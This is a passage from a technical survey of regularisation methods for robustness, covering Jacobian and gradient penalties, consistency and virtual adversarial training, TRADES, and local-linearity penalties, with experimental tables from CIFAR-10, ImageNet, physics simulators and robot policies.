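| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty reduced the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on both data sets, with almost no loss of accuracy on MNIST and a small loss on CIFAR-10. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network had the largest norm.

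Fooling the penalised networks also took larger perturbations. In most cases, a suitable penalty weight roughly doubled the size needed, without much loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the penalty alone did better than adversarial training, but the adversarial training was weak because it used single-step attacks of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed 32/255. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results under strong PGD attacks. In a single run on ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 harder to attack but had no visible effect on its accuracy under random noise.

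A very heavy penalty would drive the Jacobian J to zero. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) explains how this would affect networks whose scores are locally linear. Near an input x the scores are Jx + b, so if J is zero, only the constant term b can separate the classes. Weight decay limits the length of b, and the gap between any two scores can be at most √2 times that limit. The classifier therefore has little margin at its training points, even though its scores are constant around them.

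### The link with single-step adversarial training

Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the loss gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They also trained networks on the resulting images. Suppose that half of the training loss comes from the original image and half from its attacked copy, x + δ. To first order, the attack raises the loss by ε‖g‖_*, so

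½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ½ℓ(x) + ½(ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_*) = ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*.

This is a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the equivalence for any norm. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) makes the same expansion for training on attacked images alone, where the weight is ε.

The CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support the equivalence. A penalised network and a network trained on attacks of the matching size had almost the same gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy. Training on multi-step PGD attacks gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The choice between the l1 and l2 norms also made little difference once the penalty's weight was rescaled, because the two norms were almost exactly proportional across the trained networks.

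But the perturbations in these tests were small. At 8/255, the terms left out of the first-order formula can more than double the rise in loss, as in the 10,000-pixel example. Adversarial training includes the effect of these terms because it uses the true rise in loss rather than the first-order prediction that a gradient penalty uses.

The neglected higher-order terms can also cause training to fail. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on single-step attacks with random starting points, it had 52% accuracy under single-step attacks at epoch 57, but less than 10% under PGD with 100 steps. The network had become robust only to the attack used in training. A transformer trained with a gradient penalty did not fail this way over 100 epochs, although the two objectives agree to first order.

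### A finite-difference penalty

In 2019, Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too expensive for large networks. They replaced it with a finite difference along the gradient, and each training step does the following:

1. Compute the input gradient g.
2. Divide g by its l2 norm to get a direction d of length 1.
3. Treat d as a constant from here on, so that the software doesn't differentiate through step 1.
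4. Evaluate the loss at x + hd, with h = 0.01.
5. Add λ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)² to the loss and update the weights.

This takes two ordinary backward passes, one to the input and one to the weights. It was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10-sized ones. Finlay, Calder and colleagues had used a similar quotient a year earlier, with h = 0.001, but did not square it.

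Holding d fixed gives the same derivative with respect to the weights when the step is very small, because d is already the steepest direction and turning it slightly changes the slope only to second order.

For defence against l∞ attacks, d is instead the vector of signs of g's entries, divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. The quotient then estimates ‖g‖₁/√N, and λ can absorb the constant factor.

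A finite difference isn't exactly the gradient norm, and Finlay and Oberman count the error as an advantage. In the l2 version,

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h ≈ ‖g‖₂ + hk/2,

where k is the second derivative of the loss along d. If the loss bends upwards, k is positive and the quotient is larger than the gradient norm. Penalising the quotient therefore discourages upward curvature as well as slope, which an exact gradient penalty does not do directly.

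This effect extends only over the length of the step. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a step of Euclidean length 0.01 in the sign direction changes each value by about 0.00018, or a twentieth of one 8-bit brightness level. An attack that changes each value by 8/255 moves the image 174 times as far. The penalty can reduce curvature beyond the step only indirectly.

The error of the linear approximation did fall in Finlay and Oberman's penalised CIFAR-10 networks. They estimated its largest value for l2 perturbations of up to 0.5, using a loss based on the gap between class outputs. It was 1.80 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the most strongly penalised one, the same as for a network trained on 8/255 attacks. However, they did not measure this error for an exact gradient penalty, so the reduction may not be due to the finite difference.

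### Three conditions for a stable decision

Finlay and Oberman also proved a bound that relates the gradient at an image to the distance of the nearest error. It uses a loss equal to the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class. This loss is negative when the network is right and reaches zero when the decision changes. Write m for the distance it has to rise, which they call the loss gap. Write ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation when the perturbation has size ε or less. No perturbation smaller than ε can cause an error if

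m ≥ ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε).

The image is safe when the loss gap is large, the gradient is small and the linear approximation is accurate. Training to classify correctly widens the gap and the penalty reduces the gradient, but neither guarantees an accurate approximation (a small ω). A smaller gradient does not help if the gap shrinks with it, which is one form of gradient masking.

The CIFAR-10 measurements show how much ω can affect the bound. With λ = 1, the average l2 gradient norm was 0.35 and ω(1) was 0.05. For an image with a typical gradient and a gap of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.40 at ε = 1, so the decision is safe up to that distance. With λ = 0.1, the gradient norm was 0.58 and ω(1) was 0.50. The right-hand side rises to 1.08, which exceeds the gap, so the bound no longer guarantees the decision at that distance, mainly because the linear approximation is much worse.

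The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling the approximation error at many points and extrapolating to a maximum with extreme-value statistics, a method for predicting rare large values. The estimate was sometimes too low. For their most strongly penalised l∞ network, it implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

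### Results in 2019

Finlay and Oberman ran PGD and three other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, on 1,000 images per data set and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. For ImageNet they used top-5 error, which counts an error only if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Data and training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time |
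|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% | 20.3 hours |
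| ImageNet, penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 33.9 hours |

Training with the penalty makes CIFAR-10 networks clearly harder to attack and takes less than half as long as adversarial training. Adversarial training at 2/255 had lower error than the λ = 1 penalty in all three columns, including on clean images, though Finlay and Oberman described the penalty's results as competitive.

On ImageNet, the penalised networks resisted some small l∞ perturbations but almost none of size 8/255. They were trained with the l2 penalty, which is not the natural match for l∞ attacks. The penalty raised the average l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman did not compare these networks with an adversarially trained ImageNet network, because training one took too long.

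### Smooth activations and ImageNet

Five years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to matching adversarial training. They used double backpropagation, the unsquared l1 norm and a Swin-B already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2ε, with ε = 4/255. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives a penalty of 1.5ε‖g‖₁, which to first order matches training on single-step attacks of 6/255. The attack columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

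| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial (three-step PGD) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised network reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, without training on any perturbed images. The gap almost disappears for smaller perturbations, but adversarial training might have done better there if it had also trained on smaller perturbations. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

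Weak attacks probably don't explain the result. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's components fooled the network on only another 0.02% of images, and adding two further attacks fooled it on 0.08%. Adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network transferred poorly to the penalised one, which classified 63.6% of them correctly.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts on ImageNet had failed because the networks used ReLU. Swin transformers instead use GeLU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GeLU resembles ReLU but has no kink. To test their hypothesis, the researchers took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or a similar smooth function, SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They gave the ReLU version the same brief retraining, then trained each version for 50 epochs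 with a gradient penalty or with adversarial training. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training.

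A ReLU unit with input x, weight w and bias b has slope w when wx + b is positive and slope 0 when it is negative. Lowering b far enough would therefore remove the slope. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the kink, so double backpropagation provides no gradient for changing b. In a GeLU unit, the slope varies gradually with wx + b, so its derivative with respect to b gives the direction in which to move b.

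Gradient penalties can work with ReLU to some extent. Finlay and Oberman used it, as did Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and both groups achieved some robustness on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 failed at the high penalty weight needed to match adversarial training. Even smooth networks collapsed unless they were trained with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate. Earlier failures may therefore have had more than one cause.

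The penalty also did well on CIFAR-10, where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18. The penalised network reached 39.6% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for their adversarially trained network. But their adversarial training was not especially good, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* was more accurate than both networks, with and without an attack.

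A later test supports the ImageNet result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates the Swin-B released by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images. The model had 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The robust accuracy is consistent with the original 51.6%, since the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. In the same test, a ConvNeXt-S, a modern convolutional network, had similar robust accuracy (53.6%) but lower clean accuracy (75.0%).

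The best robust models score much higher. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had robust accuracies from 26% to 64% at 4/255 in July 2026. Some of the difference comes from model size, since an adversarially trained Swin-L, the larger version of Swin-B, reaches 59.6%.

### The loss away from the training images

Despite the remaining gap between the penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found the same average l2 gradient norm for both at ordinary images. It was 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. The curvature of the loss relative to its slope was also nearly equal, at 2.15 and 2.17.

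The two networks differ a short distance from each image. Towards the attacked version of the image, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network, and its loss soon overtook that of the adversarially trained network. A separate measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line within 4/255 was about twice as large for the penalised network. In terms of Finlay and Oberman's bound, the penalty made the gradient small but left ω larger than adversarial training did.

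Penalising the gradient at other inputs can raise robust accuracy slightly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with a gradient penalty at attacked images, its robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.5%. This requires generating attacks, which the penalty otherwise avoids. Penalising the gradient at images with random noise raised the penalised network's robust accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

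Another experiment changed the direction of the gradient instead of its length. In robust networks, the gradient tends to be large along the edges of objects, while in ordinary ones it is larger in flat areas. A network was therefore trained so that the gradient of a class score matched the pattern of edges in the image. The training term compares only directions, so it doesn't explicitly reward a small gradient. Robust accuracy still rose from zero to 35.0%, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. That robust accuracy is about 60% of what adversarial training achieves, which suggests that robustness depends partly on which pixels the network responds to.

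### Layer-by-layer penalties

A penalty can also act on each layer separately, as Gu and Rigazio's did in 2014. This avoids the second backward pass, because the Jacobian of a single layer follows directly from its weights and the slopes of its activations. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested such a penalty. For each layer it adds up

φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²

over the units i, where Wᵢ is the list of weights into the unit, zᵢ is the unit's input and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian, so the method is close to Gu and Rigazio's. It takes a few lines of code.

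Hoffman and colleagues object that layer-wise penalties restrict a network more than necessary. One layer may strongly amplify a pattern that the next layer does not respond to. The whole network is then insensitive to the pattern, but the amplification still increases the layer-wise penalty.

Martnishn compared the layer-wise penalty with four other methods and with no regularisation in 960 training runs, using small fully connected networks on images, text, tables and heart signals. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.36% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% without regularisation. The layer-wise penalty's leads over the input-gradient penalty and no regularisation are small but statistically significant, while its lead over dropout could be due to chance. It helped most on a set of 3,500 MNIST digits with 40% of the labels corrupted, where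 its accuracy was 1.3 points above the average of the other methods. None of the runs included an adversarial attack, and Martnishn cautions against extending the results to such attacks.

### Networks that simulate physical systems

Some applications need a network with nonzero sensitivity. For example, a decoder that reconstructs the full state of a physical system from a compressed description has to respond to changes in that description. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) includes a penalty of (‖Jv‖ − 1)², where J is the decoder's Jacobian, v is a random direction, and Jv is approximated by finite differences. The penalty is zero when a small change in the description produces a change of the same size in the state.

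Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, instead pull the Jacobian towards that of the real system. In a neural differential equation, a network learns how fast each quantity changes, and a numerical solver uses this to advance the simulation in small steps. Errors in one step affect all later ones. If the learned rate of change is wrong by at most e and has Lipschitz constant L, the error after time t is at most

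(e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

With e = 0.001 and t = 10, this is about 22 for L = 1 but only 0.3 for L = 0.5. A small L slows the growth of errors, but if L is too small, the network can't learn the true dynamics and e grows. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removes the need to choose L by hand.

When the true equations were known, Janvier and colleagues compared the network's derivatives with those of the equations along ten random directions. When only recorded trajectories were available, they used finite differences between successive points. They trained networks on stretches of two to five time steps, which takes little compute but usually produces unstable simulations, and compared them with networks trained on stretches of five to ten steps. The table gives the error in long simulations.

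| System | Short training | Short, with known equations | Short, with finite differences | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.010 | 264 | 0.017 |
| Rotating rigid body | 14,100 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Flame front | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 850,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Both penalties greatly reduced the error in all three systems, and in four of the six cases they brought it close to or below the error from longer training. The penalty that used the true equations was difficult to apply to the flame front because the equations' Jacobian is very large compared with a neural network's, which made the penalty's weight hard to tune. For the rigid body, the finite-difference penalty gave the lowest average error, but some of the simulated trajectories collapsed, so the network had not learned the motion correctly.

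## Penalising output change over a finite perturbation

A gradient penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at each training input. A consistency penalty instead compares the network's outputs on the input and on a perturbed copy some distance away. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λD(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the list of outputs, δ is the perturbation and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The correct label appears only in ℓ(x), so the second term also works on unlabelled inputs. When δ is random noise, researchers often call the method stability training.

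Penalising the output change between a clean run and a perturbed run requires only ordinary backpropagation through both, without second derivatives. It can also train ReLU units that a gradient penalty cannot. A ReLU unit with input −0.01 has an output of 0 and a slope of 0, so a gradient penalty has no effect on its bias. If a perturbation raises the unit's input to 0.02, its output rises from 0 to 0.02. The derivative of the squared change with respect to the bias is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so training lowers the bias and moves the unit's clean input further below the kink at 0.

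### Random copies

Suppose δ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ² in every coordinate, and D is the squared l2 distance. To first order, the output changes by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The average of ‖Jδ‖² is σ²‖J‖_F², as with random finite differences. For small noise, the consistency penalty is therefore approximately a Jacobian penalty with weight λσ². The largest terms omitted from this approximation are proportional to σ⁴.

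If coordinate i has its own noise variance σᵢ², the penalty becomes the sum of σᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖², where Jᵢ is column i of the Jacobian. Adding more noise to a coordinate therefore penalises the network more for responding to it. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a background colour that predicts the digit in a set of coloured digits. To penalise reliance on shortcuts, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, train an encoder to describe each image by a list of separate features, and add the most noise to the features that correlate most strongly with the label.

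This assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than genuine features do. If a genuine feature has the highest correlation, the penalty affects that feature most. Pal and colleagues still found no loss of performance on data without shortcuts, because the noise weakens the classifier's response to a feature without removing it.

Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh (2026), in *Stable by Construction*, add noise to a learned simulator's compressed description of a fluid, but only during training. The simulator learns to continue from states near the recorded ones, where its own small errors will take it. On three fluid-dynamics benchmarks, its errors built up more slowly than those of simulators trained without noise or with simpler forms of it.

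### Training on noisy inputs

A simpler method computes the ordinary loss on the noisy copy, without the comparison. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows when this amounts to a gradient penalty. Tikhonov regularisation adds a function's squared derivatives to the error.

For one output f with target t, the average squared error under small noise is

(f(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − t)∇²f,

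where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each input coordinate. The middle term is a gradient penalty. The last term can be negative and has no lower limit, so minimising it directly could make the function bend more and more sharply.

Bishop shows that the last term can be ignored at the minimum. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error outputs the average target for each input. Small noise shifts this function by an amount proportional to σ², so the average of f(x) − t at each input is also proportional to σ². The last term is then proportional to σ⁴, which is negligible beside the gradient penalty. Individual errors can still be large, as long as they average out.

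The result requires small noise with mean zero, equal variance and no correlation between coordinates. It also assumes a very large data set, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and training that finds the minimum. To this order, the two objectives have the same minimum but differ elsewhere, so the curvature term can still affect a network that is too small or only partly trained.

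Bishop derived a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For two classes with score s and predicted probability p, the gradient term becomes

½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇s‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is almost zero where the network is confident, so training on noisy inputs barely penalises the slope of the score there. A consistency penalty on the scores does not include this factor.

Noise has the same strength in every direction, but its effect on a trained network can differ between directions. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the ordinary loss preserves a network's response to the features that distinguish real images, while nothing preserves its response in other directions. They found this pattern in networks trained with noise, gradient penalties or attacks. They also describe "excessive robustness", in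 which robustness training goes too far.

The Jacobian approximation also explains why noise is an inefficient defence. When the network outputs a single score, the squared change in that score for one noisy copy of the input has a standard deviation of 141% of its mean, so each copy gives a poor estimate of the slope. In *PRBench*, training with noise gave no protection against AutoAttack.

### Virtual adversarial training

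Instead of a random copy, training can use the copy whose output differs most from the original. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced a penalty of this kind, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed it further. Their penalty at an input x is the largest value of

KL(p(x), p(x + r)) for ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε,

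where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) for two lists p and q. It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.037.

The search cannot start with the gradient at x. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. For small r, the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and the method finds it as follows:

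1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at r = ξd, with ξ = 0.000001.
3. Divide this gradient by its length to get a new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set r = εd.
5. Add the divergence at r to the loss and update the weights, treating r and p(x) as constants.

Step 2 is a finite difference of gradients. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so dividing the gradient at ξd by ξ gives approximately Hd. Repeating the steps is therefore power iteration on H.

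Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough in practice, and the structure of H helps explain why. With C classes, the probabilities can vary in only C − 1 independent ways, so H has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. One round removes every part of d that has no first-order effect on the output, and with two classes it finds the worst direction exactly. The method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

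The table gives error rates on ordinary test images. The random-copy method uses the same divergence but skips the search.

| Data and number of labels | No penalty | Random copy | Worst-case copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

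In the last three rows, the networks also trained on the remaining images without their labels. The penalty is largest where the decision boundary passes close to an image, so training pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters of images. This lowers the error if images in the same cluster usually have the same label. With an extra term that favoured confident predictions, a larger network reached 4.28% error on SVHN and 13.15% on CIFAR-10, the best results at the time for so few labels.

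Miyato and colleagues give two reasons why the search works better than random copies. It makes the penalty less noisy, and it penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, whereas random copies penalise the sum of all the eigenvalues. With two classes, the sum equals the largest eigenvalue, so for small perturbations only the first reason applies.

### TRADES

TRADES uses a comparison similar to the one in virtual adversarial training, but to defend against attacks rather than to reduce ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues derived it by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. Both are counts of mistakes, which have no useful derivatives, so TRADES replaces each count with a smooth upper bound.

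Let y be 1 or −1 for the two classes and s(x) the two-class score. TRADES minimises the average of

φ(y·s(x)) + max φ(s(x)·s(x + δ)/λ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where φ(a) can be log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ). This function is 1 at a = 0, larger for negative a, and close to 0 for large positive a.

The first term is an ordinary training loss. The second term bounds the boundary error because its average is at least as large as the share of inputs within ε of the decision boundary. Each of these inputs has a perturbed copy whose score is zero or of the opposite sign, so the product s(x)·s(x + δ) is zero or negative and φ is at least 1. For all other inputs φ is still positive, so they cannot bring the average below that share.

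A smaller λ gives the second term more influence. In the alternating-stripes example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that labels every stripe correctly, and a λ near zero leads to the one that gives every input the same label.

This two-class penalty depends on the margin as well as the change in score. Suppose λ = 1 and the score is 0.1 on both the input and its worst copy. The penalty is 0.99 although the score hasn't changed, because a slightly larger perturbation might flip the decision. If the scores are 3 and 2, the penalty is only 0.004.

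The multiclass version loses this property. It replaces the product of scores with the KL divergence between the two probability distributions, as *THAT* and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describe. In the same two examples, the divergence is 0 when the score stays at 0.1 and 0.031 when it falls from 3 to 2. Only the ordinary loss then encourages a wider margin.

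According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the inner search takes a few projected-gradient steps on the divergence. These steps must start slightly away from x, because the gradient is zero at x. Ordinary adversarial training would instead push the attacked copy towards the correct label. When the network misclassifies an image, the TRADES penalty favours the same wrong answer on the copy, and only the first term favours the right one.

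Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57%, whereas the defences in an earlier review had reached at most 47% against attackers with full access to the network. TRADES was also the basis of the entry that won a 2018 NeurIPS contest with about 2,000 submissions. Attacks on that entry needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average than attacks on the runner-up. These results came before AutoAttack, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

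*THAT* (2021) objects that the divergence works poorly with many classes. It sums a term for every class, and hundreds of classes with tiny probabilities can together outweigh the few plausible ones. The paper instead proposes comparing internal features through their inner products, which depend mostly on the largest entries.

### Keeping the loss straight

The bound Finlay and Oberman proved depends on the size of the gradient and on how far the loss departs from a straight line. A gradient penalty acts on the gradient's size, while other penalties act on the departure from a straight line.

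Along a single direction, one loss might have a slope of 0.1 at the training input and a constant second derivative of 10, so that it rises by 0.1r + 5r² over a distance r. Another might be linear with a slope of 1. A gradient penalty favours the first loss, but beyond r = 0.18 the first has risen more. At r = 0.5 it has risen by 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the linear loss.

A curvature penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

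‖∇ℓ(x + hd) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where d is a direction of length 1, usually one in which the loss rises steeply. For small h this is about h² times the squared length of Hd, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a ReLU network, the scores have no curvature within a linear region, so an exact second derivative misses their kinks. The difference between two gradients includes any kink that the step crosses.

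A local-linearity penalty covers the whole permitted neighbourhood. With g for the gradient at x, it is the largest value of

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If this maximum is γ, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖_* + γ. A gradient penalty reduces only the first term, and a local-linearity penalty reduces only the second. Because γ is zero for any linear loss, however steep, training with a local-linearity penalty also needs to control the slope.

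Finding γ requires an inner search. Johnson and Rim (2026) note in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that local-linearity penalties reduce the number of search steps but do not remove the search.

The loss can be curved even when the score is linear. In the 10,000-pixel example, the score is exactly linear, but an attack of 8/255 raises the loss by 1.1 more than the gradient predicts. That extra 1.1 comes entirely from converting scores into a loss. Measuring linearity on the gap between two scores avoids this problem.

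### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature can also make adversarial training with single-step attacks fail. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses the robustness it had gained against multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. This happened to the Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on single-step attacks.

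A single-step attack moves the full distance ε in the direction given by the gradient at x. Training then lowers the loss at that one point, which it can do by making the loss flat along the step or by making it rise and fall again. Suppose the loss rises by 4t(1 − t) after a fraction t of the full step. Extrapolating from the initial slope gives a rise of 4 for the full step, but the actual rise is zero. Halfway along, the loss has risen by 1, and an attack with smaller steps can find that point. The loss may be higher still in directions that the single-step attack never tries.

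A local-linearity penalty would be at least 4 in this example, because the prediction at the end of the step is wrong by 4. Another remedy requires less computation. It compares the direction of the gradient at x with that at a random point within the permitted distance. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. Johnson and Rim list this as one method that prevents catastrophic overfitting, along with random starting points and a learning rate that rises and falls during training. Random starting points were not enough to prevent it in the Swin transformer.

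### Sensitive directions without input gradients

The methods above either find steep directions by differentiating with respect to the input or choose directions at random. Johnson and Rim instead obtain directions from an ordinary run of a ReLU network.

Let z be the list of inputs to one layer's ReLU units, and let v be the negative part of z, scaled to length 1. The layer's output is then z − v(v·z). For example, if z = (3, −4), the negative part is (0, −4), so v = (0, −1) and the formula gives (3, 0), the same as ReLU. For a given input, each ReLU layer therefore acts like a matrix that removes the input's component along a single direction.

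Substituting this into a network with L linear layers and multiplying out gives a sum of two matrices. The first is the matrix of the network without its ReLUs, which is the same for every input. The second varies with the input but has rank at most L − 1, so it responds to at most L − 1 independent input directions.

To compute the penalty, Johnson and Rim take what each ReLU layer adds to its input, which is zero where the input is positive and cancels the input where it is negative. They pass this through the remaining linear layers, without the ReLUs, to get a list of score changes φ. They then add γφ to the network's scores, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalise the loss of the network's original prediction. The method uses no perturbed image, and the update needs only an ordinary backward pass.

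They first tested whether adversarial attacks depend on these directions. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the method gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of test images using perturbations with an l2 norm of up to a tenth of the image's. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations cut the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

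The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after training with the penalty or with PGD attacks. Perturbation sizes are fractions of the image's l2 norm.

| Size | Ordinary training | Low-rank penalty | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

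One pass through the training data took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 seconds with 40-step PGD. Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches both forms of adversarial training for sizes up to about 0.02. But attacks of that size hardly affect even the ordinary network, and the penalty's advantage over that network is only 34 images in 10,000. The results at 0.075 and 0.15 are better evidence that the penalty works but is weaker than adversarial training. The directions come from the ReLU pattern at the original image, so they become less accurate as a perturbation changes that pattern. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and make no claim about larger images.

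### Robot policies

A robot can turn a small error in what it observes into a large error in what it does, because each action changes what it observes next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, derive a limit on the reward that a robot loses this way. The limit is proportional to

H·Mᴴ·(e + Kη),

where H is the number of time steps, M is the Lipschitz constant of the environment's response, e is the initial policy's distance from an expert's, K limits the policy's Jacobian and η is the size of the observation error. With M = 1.1 and H = 100, the factor Mᴴ is about 14,000, so the limit is far too loose to predict success rates. It does show why a smaller K should help.

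The policy in their experiments is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with noise in its observations and actions, and added two penalties. The first is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation, with a cap on very large values. The second penalises the difference between the average actions of the current policy and its previous version on the same observation, so that the policy changes gradually.

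They tested the policy on simulated tasks with shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly hidden images. Its average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method without these penalties. On shifted images, the rates were only 42.1% and 39.5%. With rotated images and noisy actions together, they were 78.7% and 78.2%. Raising the noise gradually as the policy improved increased the 78.7% to 82.1%, so most of the gain in that test came from the training schedule. But removing either penalty lowered success in one set of tasks.

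### Consistency training of language models

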